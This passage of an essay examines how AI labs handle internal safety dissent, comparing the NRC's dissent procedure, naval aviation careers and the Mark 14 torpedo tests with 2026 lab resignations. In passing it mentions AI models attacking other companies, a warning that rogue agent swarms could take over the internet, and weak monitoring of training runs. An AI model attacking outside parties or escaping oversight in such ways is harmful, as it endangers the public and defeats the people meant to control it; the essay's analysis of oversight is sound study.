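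OpenAI made a more definite concession in May 2024, after Vox reported that departing staff had to sign agreements never to criticise the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. One departing employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign, though he expected this to cost him about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's equity. Within a week of the first story, OpenAI told former staff that it would not enforce the agreements.

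Of the cases here, this one gives the best evidence that public dissent changed a lab's rules. OpenAI was responding directly to the story, and it dropped the terms that people had complained about. But reporters had the documents, the terms were hard to defend, and dropping them did the company very little harm compared with slowing a training run.

Thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind went further that June in an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced AI". They asked labs to let staff raise concerns about risks openly, to give them an anonymous route to the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in October. The letter may have encouraged it, but the company had promised staff a hotline in March, and whistleblowers had also complained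 to the US financial regulator about its agreements.

### The resignations of 2026

In February 2026, safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly resigned within about a week of each other (Barrett, 2026, *AI safety shake-up*). Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote that the world was "in peril" but did not name a decision the company should reverse. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plan to put ads in ChatGPT, but the company went ahead with them.

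Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September drew much more attention. Coxon, 27, had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He gave up his equity when he left. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) reports that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but believed they had to win the race because no rival would be as responsible.

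Coxon's complaint was narrower than the headlines about it. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the labs' safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, but he did not call it fake. He also thought that private companies should not decide alone whether to develop AI of this kind.

Two Anthropic researchers then publicly backed much of what he had said. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads the Cognitive Oversight team, stressed that he was speaking for himself. He said senior staff were the most worried, and that researchers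 could only "nudge" models towards better behaviour.

Their agreement made it harder to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled former employee. But in the posts Nolan quotes, neither of them asked Anthropic to stop a particular run or test, so a manager who wanted to know what to do differently would have learned little from their warning.

### What followed in Congress and at the labs

Within three days, dozens of members of Congress had called for action, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. Negotiators were discussing whether to make AI companies show that they were taking reasonable precautions, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen,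 2026). By 29 September the talks had stalled, and *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that senators might not manage to introduce a bill before the November election.

Senators are unlikely to have drafted a bill in the two days after Coxon's post, so he probably drew attention to work already under way. But he did give outsiders arguments. In a letter published by the campaign group ARI (2026), a coalition urged Senate leaders to adopt binding safety standards, citing "multiple whistleblower accounts" alongside the summer's incidents. The speaker of New York's city council asked Coxon to testify in October as councillors considered a package of AI bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

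Coxon's most alarming claim may also have put some people off. He had written that people building AI believed it could "kill us all by the end of the decade". A senior Democrat on one congressional committee told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who made such extreme predictions usually damaged their own credibility. Mitchell's opponents could similarly attack his boldest claims and ignore the sound ones. But Mitchell could support his case by sinking a ship, and nobody can test a prediction of human extinction that way.

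On 12 September, four days after Coxon's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down. Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals*. Amodei had already signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had paused some training to investigate their models' attacks on other companies. He warned that swarms of rogue agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*. That warning sounds more like a response to the summer's attacks than to one resignation, though Coxon may have affected when Amodei spoke.

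David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, made a more practical proposal when he resigned in October. He argued in The Atlantic that labs should learn from nuclear power stations, which use layers of backup and slow, careful planning so that a single mistake cannot cause a disaster. According to Constantin, OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. OpenAI had already announced much of this. It had also proposed safety cases several days before the essay appeared, so the essay cannot have caused that proposal, though Robinson may have argued for something similar while he worked there.

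### When the people who object leave

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman analysed the choice these people faced. Someone unhappy with an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. The people who care most about quality often leave first, even though their complaints would have been the most effective. Hirschman had seen this in Nigeria, where the customers who most minded the railway's poor service switched to lorries. With those customers gone and the state covering the railway's losses, its managers had little reason to improve the service, and it stayed bad.

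Suppose three members of a ten-person safety team would insist on stopping a dubious test. If all three resign, the seven less worried members will make the next decision, along with recruits who may have heard about the dispute and taken the job anyway. The lab might then receive fewer internal warnings even though its tests are just as dangerous. Fuller's absence from Salisbury Plain did similar harm, and OpenAI lost an experienced advocate for safety when Jan Leike left its Superalignment team.

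Threatening to resign can still have some force. OpenAI's staff got Altman reinstated in 2023 by threatening to leave, but nobody has organised a threat of that size over safety. One employee whom the company can easily replace has much less bargaining power.

Hirschman also saw that leaving an organization works differently when those who leave still have to live with what it does. A passenger can stop using a bad railway, but a researcher who resigns from a lab is still exposed to whatever it builds. In such cases, he thought, the choice was between speaking from inside and from outside. Coxon can now say what he likes to politicians, but he no longer sees what the labs are doing, so his evidence will go out of date.

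Mavericks who stay may find that their colleagues get used to them. Hirschman described how officials in the Johnson administration who doubted the Vietnam War became licensed dissenters, whose objections everyone could predict and discount. Johnson reportedly greeted one of them, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Hubinger and Marks could end up in the same position if Anthropic lets them speak freely but never changes a plan because of what they say.

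### How the nuclear regulator handles dissent

A formal dissent channel is meant to let people object without resigning or going to the press. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects reactors, has one of the most developed. Its staff can file a differing professional opinion against a technical, legal or policy position that the agency has already adopted, and a separate process covers objections to drafts. NRC (2023) sets out the procedure:

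1. The employee first raises the disagreement informally. If that fails, they submit a written account of the agency's position, their own view and what could happen if the agency does not change course.
2. A programme manager checks within ten business days whether the case qualifies, and may try to settle it informally.
3. The agency appoints a panel, normally of three people, including one from a list the employee can supply. Where possible, it leaves out anyone who helped to form the disputed position.
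4. The panel agrees a summary of the dispute with the employee, investigates, and aims to report within 75 business days. It should not consider the employee's motives.
5. A senior manager aims to decide within another 30 business days and gives written reasons. The panel's recommendations are not binding.
6. An employee who is still dissatisfied can appeal to the agency's top official or, in some cases, to its commissioners.

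Someone who wants confidentiality can ask a manager to submit the opinion and speak for them. The procedure's main weakness is that the person who decides normally runs the office that produced the disputed document. It was also slow, with a target of 135 business days (about six months) for a decision and another 77 for an appeal.

In *NRC's Decision Making*, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises the NRC, describes how an NRC employee named Pruett challenged the agency's decision to let the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona keep running while one of its emergency generators was out of service. One of Pruett's candidates joined the panel that reviewed the challenge, management chose the other three members, and a majority sided with management. The challenge failed, but it led the panel to make 18 observations about the agency's procedures, including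 a recommendation for clearer guidance on requests like this if they became more common.

### Do people who use the channel suffer for it?

Reviews in 1987, 1989 and 1994 all found fear of reprisal among staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program*. In a 2013 survey of staff who had formally objected, probably mostly to drafts, about three-quarters reported poor performance reviews afterwards. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) adds that 63 per cent of respondents felt excluded from work and only 32 per cent thought the agency had fully considered their views. A later survey of people who had filed differing professional opinions had very few respondents, but all of them felt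 excluded and passed over for advancement, according to Utility Dive.

These surveys record what objectors believed, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. A 2010 audit provides better evidence. The inspector general confirmed that several people had received lower ratings soon after objecting, but could not establish that their objections were the reason. The agency's later study of reprisal, released in the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), found about five reported cases in three years and did not conclude that reprisal was widespread. Still, about a third of staff thought that using the formal processes harmed people's careers.

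The study treated that belief as a problem in itself, because staff who hear that a colleague was punished may keep quiet even if the story is false. OpenAI dismissed three employees who had safety concerns. Whatever the company's reasons, their former colleagues may believe they were punished for those concerns and keep quiet as well.

Still, the NRC's experience shows that an organisation can become more open. In 1998, 45 per cent of its staff thought it was safe to speak up, and by 2015 the figure was 77 per cent. Progress was uneven, though. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Use of Anti-gag Clauses* (2024) found that the agency's nondisclosure agreements did not comply with a federal law protecting employees' right to report wrongdoing. OpenAI's exit agreements were harsher, but the NRC's agreements fell short even though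 the agency had a formal dissent programme.

Congress and the White House have recently pressed the NRC to work faster. Participants in a workshop run by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) argued that the agency should hear differing opinions without letting them take up disproportionate resources. In March 2026 the agency cut its target for deciding these cases to between 11 and 21 business days, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Staff assigned to a case now work on nothing else, and a screening tool ranks each case by its importance to safety. The agency handles about ten or fewer formal disagreements a year, so a lab could probably run something similar. But if the two sides disagree mainly about how serious the danger is, whoever does the ranking could settle the dispute before the panel meets.

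### What the labs offer their staff

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) distinguishes channels that report a concern from channels that resolve it. A reporting channel makes leaders aware of a disagreement but does little to oblige them to respond. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends the NRC's approach, which includes a panel, an appeal and a representative for anyone who wants to stay anonymous. Her proposals are for an AI project run by the US government, but a private lab could adopt them too.

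The labs' own policies mostly concern how staff can report problems. OpenAI's 2024 policy gives staff ways to raise concerns, including a hotline, and forbids retaliation. Anthropic's 2024 safety framework promised an anonymous way to report suspected breaches of the framework, and said that agreements with staff would not stop them from raising safety concerns in public. Such policies are more useful to someone who has seen a colleague break a rule than to someone who thinks the lab is following reckless rules.

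The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about poor monitoring had this second kind of complaint. Under the NRC's procedure, a panel including a member they nominated would have examined whether the monitoring was adequate. An executive could still have refused to improve it, but would have had to give reasons in writing and face an appeal. The reply they got, which put the schedule first, would have looked weak as a written answer to a technical finding.

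No panel could have met in time to help OpenAI's on-call staff on 27 June. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes letting any member of the technical staff halt a training run at once. She suggests requiring senior approval for any pause of more than an hour, and approval from increasingly senior people for longer pauses, because somebody could misuse this power to sabotage the project. OpenAI has given a similar power to staff who receive its most severe alerts, but it has not said whether an engineer who is worried but has received no alert can use it.

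## Do career paths matter more than arguments?

An engineer who can halt a training run for an hour needs more senior people to keep it halted. Those people were usually promoted for reasons that had little to do with safety. Stephen Rosen thinks promotion largely explains which armed forces changed in peacetime. On his theory, a sound argument rarely changes an organisation until people who already accept it hold the senior posts.

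### Rosen's theory, step by step

In *Winning the Next War*, Rosen argues that change begins when respected senior officers notice a lasting shift in the conditions their service faces, such as new commitments across an ocean or the arrival of aircraft. They don't need detailed intelligence about a particular enemy. They develop a "theory of victory", an account of how their side will win the next war, and turn it into tasks that officers can practise. For example, if the theory is that aircraft will decide battles at sea, one task is launching a carrier's aircraft quickly and landing them safely.

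The last step is a promotion pathway that makes the new work help an officer's career about as much as the old work does. Without one, ambitious officers will avoid the new work and enthusiasts will retire in the middle ranks. If the pathway lasts, the younger officers eventually command fleets and approve manuals themselves, and nobody has to persuade them. This takes about a generation, because a young officer needs twenty years or more to become an admiral. Haelig notes that officers with outdated methods often stay in their posts in peacetime, which also slows the change.

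Rosen uses the same reasoning to explain why President Kennedy's pressure on the US Army over guerrilla war had so little effect. Although Kennedy could give orders, the Army decided who became a general, and advising foreign troops on how to fight guerrillas did little for an officer's career.

### William Moffett and the naval aviators

Rosen's best-known example is American naval aviation under William Moffett, who had the standing in the Navy that Billy Mitchell lacked. Moffett had commanded a battleship. He had also won the Medal of Honor after taking the cruiser *Chester* into the harbour of Veracruz in 1914 without navigational help, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command. He became the first chief of the Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics in 1921 and held the post for almost twelve years, until he died in the crash of the airship *Akron*.

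The new bureau bought aircraft, but Moffett also wanted control over people. The Bureau of Navigation, which handled personnel despite its name, had the formal power to assign officers. Moffett could recommend where aviators should serve, and he spent years fighting to get his recommendations followed. He could not build up a group of experienced aviators if another bureau could send his best pilots to battleships whenever it liked.

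In 1925, flying was a poor career move for naval officers, and naval flyers took their complaints to Dwight Morrow's board on military aviation. Time's *ARMY & NAVY* reports that a Commander Rogers told the board about an officer with some ten letters of praise on his record, none from his time in aviation. Rogers wanted a separate promotion list for aviators.

Moffett opposed a separate corps for aviators. He remembered that other officers had looked down on the Navy's engineers when they formed one. He wanted aviators to remain ordinary naval officers who could go on to command ships and fleets, and he reportedly told a group of them that they would not secede from the Navy but "take it over".

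The law of 24 June 1926 made this easier. According to HistoryCentral, it required naval aviators to command aviation schools, air stations and flying units, and either naval aviators or naval aviation observers to command carriers. Observers had trained in aviation without qualifying as pilots, as Moffett had done in 1922. A young pilot could now see a route to commanding a major ship, and an older officer who wanted to command a carrier had to learn about flying first.

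The second effect produced results sooner. Ernest King qualified as a pilot in 1927, aged 48, then commanded the carrier *Lexington* and succeeded Moffett at the bureau. By 1942 he was running the whole Navy. William Halsey qualified at 52 so that he could command the *Saratoga*, and he led carrier forces early in the Pacific war. Neither man had spent twenty years rising through aviation.

Career aviators took about as long to reach senior posts as Rosen would expect. John Towers learned to fly in 1911 and became chief of the Bureau of Aeronautics in 1939. *Innovation in Carrier Aviation* (Hone, Friedman and Mandeles, 2011) describes the circle of aviation officers advising him by 1941. They included Marc Mitscher, who later commanded the Navy's fast carriers in the Pacific, and a young lieutenant, George Anderson, who became the Navy's top officer in 1961. Forrest Sherman, who qualified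 as a pilot in 1922, reached that position in 1949.

Even then, many aviators thought they had too little power. *Time* reported during the war that Towers was the only one of about a dozen qualified flyers to have won a top job. The others had been held back by the admirals' indifference to aviation and by a rule that officers needed sea duty to become admirals. According to *Bureau of Aeronautics*, a history of the bureau's administration, aviators were not satisfied with their say in high-level planning until 1943, when the Navy created a deputy chief of naval operations for air. Late in the war they still complained that King, himself a pilot, had never given aviation proper recognition.

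### What promoted specialists do with a warning

Joseph Reeves, another battleship officer who had trained as an observer, rose to command the US Fleet. In May 1936 he warned the Navy Department that the fleet needed aircraft that could fight other aircraft, because its so-called fighters could not destroy enemy bombers. According to Hone and colleagues, the first objections came from the Bureau of Aeronautics. Carrier doctrine held that the best defence was to sink the enemy's carriers, and every fighter on deck took the place of a bomber. Mitscher, then at the bureau, suggested removing one fighter squadron from each carrier until they had settled the argument.

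But the bureau began studying a new fighter in October and asked manufacturers for designs the following March, ten months after Reeves's letter. The designs disappointed the bureau, partly because the fleet's own rule on safe landing speeds excluded heavier and more powerful aircraft.

Reeves's warning got a serious answer because he was the fleet's commander, which supports Rosen's argument. But the people who resisted it were also aviation specialists, and they had a doctrine of their own to defend. A promotion pathway can put people in charge who understand one danger, but they may be slow to recognise the next.

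### The Marines and amphibious landing

The US Marine Corps followed a similar course. In 1921 Earl Ellis, a Marine officer, gave the Corps' commandant, John Lejeune, a 30,000-word plan for seizing islands in a war with Japan, according to DVIDS. Lejeune shared his view, and said in a 1923 lecture that appears in *Evolution of Modern Amphibious Warfare, 1920-1941* that the Marines' most important peacetime duty was to keep a force ready to support the fleet in war. Ellis died that year, so the idea then depended on people who stayed in the Corps.

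In December 1933 the Marine Corps created the Fleet Marine Force, which gave officers permanent posts where they could practise landings. John Russell had proposed the force and became commandant in 1934. He also secured a law that replaced promotion by seniority with selection by boards of officers. Alexander Vandegrift served on the new force's staff, led the landing on Guadalcanal in 1942 and became commandant in 1944. He rose that quickly because he was already an experienced officer when the force began.

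Marines at the Corps' schools in Quantico finished a landing manual in January 1934. The Navy adopted a revised version in 1938 and the Army did so in 1941, according to the National Park Service's *Marines in World War II Commemorative Series*. *Getting the Shells to Fall Where You Want Them* argues that the Marines' approach gave too little weight to flexible and continuous supporting fire, which challenges the traditional view that they had solved every foreseeable problem before the war. The new posts and promotions helped spread both the doctrine and its mistakes.

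### Was it careers, or pressure and money?

Outside pressure and budgets could also explain both cases. The Navy's leaders opposed a separate aviation bureau in 1919 and changed their minds when Mitchell threatened to take their aircraft. The Washington treaty of 1922 limited battleships but let the United States turn two unfinished battlecruisers into the aircraft carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. The 1926 law also launched a five-year programme to give the Navy 1,000 useful aircraft. The Marines faced budget cuts and possible abolition, which gave them a strong motive to find a distinctive mission.

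This case also poses a problem for Rosen's argument that civilians cannot make an innovation last because they don't control promotion. A board led by a banker recommended reserving carrier commands for aviators, and Congress made this law. Rosen can reply that the aviators had asked for better career prospects and that Moffett had prepared the way. But Congress still had to act, and without the law King and Halsey would have had less reason to learn to fly.

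Kennedy's failure to change the Army is the best evidence that careers mattered as well, since the Army was under strong pressure but offered no attractive career in guerrilla war. British naval aviation also had influential supporters outside the Navy but no good route to senior naval rank. These cases suggest that pressure is often not enough without a career path. It is unclear whether a career path would have worked without pressure, because the American aviators and the Marines had both.

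### How a small disadvantage grows

Suppose an organisation recruits 6,400 people, of whom 640 are safety specialists. Recruits need three promotions to reach the top posts. At each stage, the organisation promotes only a quarter of the specialists but half of the other staff.

| Stage | Specialists | Others | Specialists' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | 640 | 5,760 | 10% |
| After first promotion | 160 | 2,880 | 5.3% |
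| After second promotion | 40 | 1,440 | 2.7% |
| After third promotion | 10 | 720 | 1.4% |

If specialists make up a share *p* of recruits, are promoted at *r* times everyone else's rate, and need *n* promotions to reach the top, their share of the top posts is *prⁿ* ÷ (*prⁿ* + 1 − *p*). Here that is 0.0125 ÷ 0.9125, or about 1.4 per cent.

Recruiting twice as many specialists would raise their share of the top posts to only about 3 per cent, while promoting them at the same rate as everyone else would raise it to 10 per cent. Even a mild disadvantage compounds with each promotion, so specialists promoted at 80 per cent of the normal rate would hold only 5.4 per cent of the top posts. Resignations have the same effect, because specialists who leave can't be promoted.

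These figures are illustrative, and labs do not publish the data needed for real ones. Labs also fill many senior posts from outside. But the calculation shows how a company could hire plenty of safety researchers, treat each only a little worse than their colleagues, and end up with hardly any among the people who approve releases.

### Who reaches the top at AI labs?

At OpenAI, safety staff advise the company's leaders, who decide on releases. A committee led by Zico Kolter can halt a release. Kolter's research at Carnegie Mellon University includes ways of defeating chatbots' safeguards, but he is a part-time director and did not rise through the company. Among those leaders, Sam Altman came from start-up investing, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, rose through work on reinforcement learning and training large models.

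Under Anthropic's 2024 safety framework, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether a model was safe enough to release. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has a better claim to be a safety specialist than most people in his position, because he led safety research at OpenAI and co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", an influential 2016 paper. Jared Kaplan, who became the Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, is a physicist best known for showing that language models improve predictably as they get larger. Both men co-founded the company, so their careers are weak evidence of whether a junior safety researcher can rise through a lab.

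Amodei's case also doesn't fit a simple version of Rosen's theory. He is a former safety researcher, but Anthropic did not slow its work under him when OpenAI did in August 2026. Anthropic's safeguards may have justified continuing, but a leader's background in safety does not guarantee caution.

Below the top, the people in charge of safety at OpenAI changed often.

| Person | Safety post at OpenAI | Time in post | Earlier work | Next move |
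|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Head of alignment | Just over three years, to May 2024 | Safety research at DeepMind | Anthropic |
| John Schulman | Scientific lead for alignment | Under three months, to August 2024 | Reinforcement learning at OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Aleksander Madry | Head of preparedness | About nine months, to July 2024 | Research at MIT on making AI reliable | AI reasoning research at OpenAI |
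| Lilian Weng | Head of safety systems | Under two years, to November 2024 | Robotics and applied research at OpenAI | Left the company |
| Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | Head of preparedness | About nine months, to spring 2025 | Responsible AI at Facebook | Health work, then recruiting, at OpenAI |
| Josh Achiam | Head of mission alignment | About 17 months, to February 2026 | Safety research at OpenAI | Chief futurist at OpenAI |

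The head of preparedness oversees tests for severe dangers such as hacking and biological weapons. After Candela moved on, OpenAI had no permanent head of preparedness until February 2026, when it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic. Some of the six had strong safety backgrounds, but only Leike kept his post for more than two years, so the others had little time to train successors and see them promoted.

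Moffett's twelve years are a high standard to judge others by, since his next two successors each served only about three years, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command. OpenAI also lost several senior people outside safety in 2024, including its chief technology officer, so the turnover in safety may reflect instability across the company more than hostility to safety. Either way, a new head needs time to learn which warnings to trust and may have to rebuild relations with the executives who make the final decision.

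OpenAI has promoted at least one person from within, Saachi Jain, who worked on safety research before she became head of safety systems. It would help to know whether she could have stopped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra herself.

### What happened when OpenAI merged its safety teams

OpenAI closed or absorbed several safety teams between 2024 and 2026. After ending the Superalignment team, it disbanded its AGI Readiness team in October 2024. That team had studied whether the company and the world were ready for AI that matched or exceeded human abilities. Miles Brundage, who had led its work, left to do independent research. In September 2025 OpenAI moved its model behaviour team, about fourteen people who worked on problems such as sycophancy, into the larger post-training group. In February 2026 it ended the mission alignment team and moved its members to other parts of the company.

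Moffett's opposition to a separate corps offers some support for such mergers. He wanted aviators to move to other duties after a few years and new officers to replace them, so that eventually every officer would know something about flying. Madry may have similarly taken useful knowledge into reasoning research. The model behaviour staff could also do more about sycophancy by working with the people who trained the models than by complaining about a finished model.

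But the aviators had commands reserved for them as well as a place in the ordinary Navy. OpenAI has not announced a comparable rule that only people who have done safety work may lead post-training or approve a release. Without one, closing a safety team removes a senior post its members could have won and leaves them competing for promotion with colleagues whose results may be easier to measure. A lab could show whether this has happened by publishing how many members of closed teams had senior jobs two years later.

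The evidence on pay is mixed. In August 2025, OpenAI included safety staff in a special bonus, along with engineers and people working on larger models. That December, it advertised for a head of preparedness at $555,000 a year plus shares. So the company was willing to pay well for safety work, although rival labs were reportedly offering some researchers packages worth tens of millions of dollars or more. But safety researchers who are paid partly in shares may reduce the value of their own pay if they delay a profitable product.

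Promotion may matter more than salary, but labs disclose very little about how they decide whom to promote. Managers can easily credit a team for a successful launch. But when someone stops a test they consider dangerous, their manager may never learn whether they prevented a disaster or wasted a month. If promotion committees count only visible achievements, staff will notice that raising concerns doesn't help their careers, even if the company sincerely tells them to speak up.

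### Can a slow mechanism work in a fast industry?

A talented researcher who is promoted every eighteen months would need four and a half years to win three promotions. OpenAI went from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra in less than four years, so that researcher would reach a top post too late to influence any of the releases in between.

A career path can still be useful when technology changes quickly. Naval aircraft changed enormously while Moffett's aviators were rising through the ranks. Hone and colleagues report that the Navy's 1934 torpedo bomber could carry a 1,000-pound torpedo 700 miles, while the 1939 design could carry 1,600 pounds 1,200 miles. Officers who had started in wood-and-canvas biplanes could still judge the new aircraft. Safety researchers may likewise keep some of their judgement as models change, especially about how tests fail and how people explain away bad results.

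Fast growth creates more senior posts, which should shorten the wait, but it helps specialists only if they get a fair share of those posts. OpenAI grew from about 770 employees in November 2023 to roughly 3,000 by August 2025. The US Navy grew from 4,112 pilots in 1941 to 49,819 in 1945, and aviators were still complaining about being passed over for the highest ranks. Growth also brings in many newcomers, who learn what the company rewards from whoever is already in charge.

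War can speed up change much more. The Ukrainian colonel Mykyta Zhuiko argues in *Shaping the Modern Adaptation and Innovation Model* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that Rosen's long timetable belongs to an industrial age. Ukraine made its drone forces a separate branch in February 2024, two years after Russia's full-scale invasion. Volunteers and small units had tested methods in combat, and the state adopted the ones that worked. Robert Brovdi, whose unit became the model for the new branch, took command of it in 2025.

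That seriously challenges Rosen's timetable but is weaker evidence against his views on promotion, since Ukraine put a successful practitioner in charge. Ukrainian units could also show within days that a drone had hit its target. A safety researcher's best work may have no visible result, and a lab that waits for equally clear evidence may get it only from an accident.

The quicker option is to require experience of the new work for powerful posts, which is how King and Halsey came into aviation. A lab could require anyone who approves a major training run or release to have spent, say, six months investigating safety incidents. Executives could meet this requirement within a year. Some would treat it as a formality, and specialists might resent them as the Navy's career aviators resented King, but the people reading safety alerts would at least have experience handling them.

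## Do independent tests and audits settle the argument?

An experienced engineer's view that a test is dangerous is still an opinion, and a manager with a deadline can disagree. A trial can settle such a dispute, but only if both sides accept its conditions. The 1921 trial that sank the *Ostfriesland* settled very little, because the US Navy and Billy Mitchell each took from it what they already believed. The Navy went on to test aircraft carriers far more thoroughly, but it also went to war with a torpedo it had barely tested.

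### War games and the Fleet Problems

The U.S. Naval War College ran more than 300 war games between the world wars, many of them against an imaginary Japan. Officers moved model ships across a floor marked with a grid. Each side received only the information a real commander would have had, and umpires worked out the damage from agreed tables. In the early 1920s, students could command several carriers at once, which the real Navy could not yet do.

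The games showed that a carrier delivers its force in a single burst, when its aircraft attack together, and then has to land and rearm them, while a battleship can keep firing for hours. The number of aircraft a carrier could launch at once therefore mattered a great deal. Joseph Reeves headed the college's tactics department before he took command of the fleet's aircraft in 1925. He drilled the crew of the *Langley*, the Navy's first carrier, until they could launch and land aircraft much faster, and he roughly tripled the number on board. Sailors could now test an idea from a game with model ships by timing real launches and landings.

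The Navy tested such ideas at sea in the Fleet Problems, 21 exercises held between 1923 and 1940. Planners split the fleet into opposing sides and gave each an objective, such as attacking or defending the Panama Canal, but let the commanders make their own plans. Umpires on board the ships ruled on hits and damage. Afterwards the commanders explained their decisions to hundreds of fellow officers, who could criticise them, and the Navy printed reports for the rest of the service.

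In the first exercise, the attackers had no carrier, so a battleship launched one aircraft to represent a carrier's whole air group. It reached the canal unnoticed and dropped miniature bombs, and the umpires ruled that it had destroyed a spillway. In January 1929 the Navy tried the same attack with a real carrier. Vice Admiral William Pratt sent the *Saratoga* on a wide sweep away from his battleships, with one cruiser as escort. About seventy of its aircraft attacked the canal around dawn, and the umpires credited them with wrecking locks. They also ruled that the defenders had sunk the *Saratoga* more than once that day.

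Aviators could point to the locks and battleship officers to the carrier, but neither side could easily dismiss the other's evidence, because the same umpires had ruled on both and they could try again the next year. Over many exercises, officers learned that a carrier could hit very hard but was unlikely to survive if the enemy found it first. It needed good scouting aircraft and the freedom to leave the slow battleships behind. Pratt, who had seen the result for himself, became the Navy's top officer in 1930 and was then in a position to use it. Still, officers argued until 1941 about how closely carriers should stay with the battleships.

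The exercises were less useful for submarines. Umpires usually treated a submarine as sunk once aircraft or destroyers spotted it, so captains learned to stay deep and aim by sound, which worked badly in war. The Navy replaced roughly 30 per cent of its submarine captains in 1942, many of them for poor results. The exercises also hid the fact that torpedoes ran too deep. Crews set practice torpedoes to pass safely beneath the target, so one that ran deeper than its setting still looked like a success.

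### The Experimental Mechanised Force

A promising trial can also fail to change anything. In 1927 the British Army assembled the Experimental Mechanised Force on Salisbury Plain, combining tanks and armoured cars with motorised artillery, engineers, and machine-gunners in lorries and half-tracks. In manoeuvres that September, it repeatedly beat an infantry division and a cavalry brigade. But the force was hard to keep together because its vehicles travelled at very different speeds, and its lorries had no armour.

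Sir George Milne, the head of the Army, spoke that month of creating an armoured division. The force trained again in 1928, but in November Milne announced that the Army would break it up. Money was short, and he wanted to spread motor vehicles through the infantry and cavalry. Sir Archibald Montgomery-Massingberd, who commanded the troops in southern England and later succeeded Milne, thought the force was damaging the morale of the older branches.

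These reasons had some merit, since many of the vehicles were already out of date and the Army had an empire to garrison. But nobody had decided in advance what the Army would do if the mechanised force won. Once the trial had shown that such a force could beat a traditional one in open country, the generals had to choose between it and the regiments most of them came from. The American secretary of war, Dwight Davis, saw the British trials in 1927 and ordered the US Army to form a similar force, which lasted about three months.

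The US Navy's carrier program did not depend on one trial in this way. Aviation had its own bureau and budget, and the Navy kept holding its Fleet Problem exercises whether or not the admirals liked the previous results.

### The Mark 14 torpedo

The Mark 14 was the standard torpedo of the newer American submarines in 1941. The Navy's torpedo station at Newport had developed it for the Bureau of Ordnance, which bought the Navy's weapons. Its secret exploder was supposed to detect a ship's magnetic field and set off the charge beneath the hull, where it would do the most damage. Each torpedo cost about $10,000, and the bureau was reluctant to destroy any in tests. In 1926 the Navy had fired two live torpedoes with an early version of the exploder at an old submarine. One passed underneath without exploding and the other sank it. The Navy did not test the exploder live against a ship again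 before the war.

Captains began complaining almost at once. In December 1941 Tyrell Jacobs of the submarine *Sargo* fired thirteen torpedoes in a series of attacks and hit nothing, although he had tracked some of his targets for nearly an hour. He broke radio silence to question the torpedo's reliability. The bureau's experts tended to blame bad aim or poor maintenance rather than their torpedo, and sometimes they must have been right, because inexperienced captains do miss. The reports were easy to dismiss because every failed attack had at least two possible explanations.

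Charles Lockwood took command of the submarines based in Western Australia in May 1942. By then crews had fired hundreds of torpedoes in combat. When the bureau told him it knew of no fault in them, he had his staff buy a fishing net and hang it in a bay near Albany. On 20 June the submarine *Skipjack* fired a torpedo at the net from 850 yards, with a practice head loaded to weigh as much as a real warhead. The torpedo was set to run at 10 feet but cut the net at 25. The next day a torpedo set to 10 feet went through at 18, and one set to run at the surface went through at 11. On average, the three torpedoes ran about 11 feet too deep.

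The bureau objected that Lockwood's crews had not balanced the torpedoes properly. Lockwood repeated the trial more carefully in July and got much the same result. Admiral Ernest King, who ran the Navy, then pressed the bureau to do its own tests, and on 1 August it conceded that the Mark 14 ran about ten feet too deep. The station at Newport had calibrated the torpedo with practice heads that were lighter than live ones. The torpedo's depth sensor also sat where flowing water distorted its reading.

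### Why did a fishing net succeed where captains had failed?

With a net as the target, the result didn't depend on the captain's skill, because the net did not move and anyone could measure the depth of a hole in it. The bureau could still dispute the conditions, but by making a specific objection it had in effect told Lockwood what evidence would change its mind, and he could answer with another trial.

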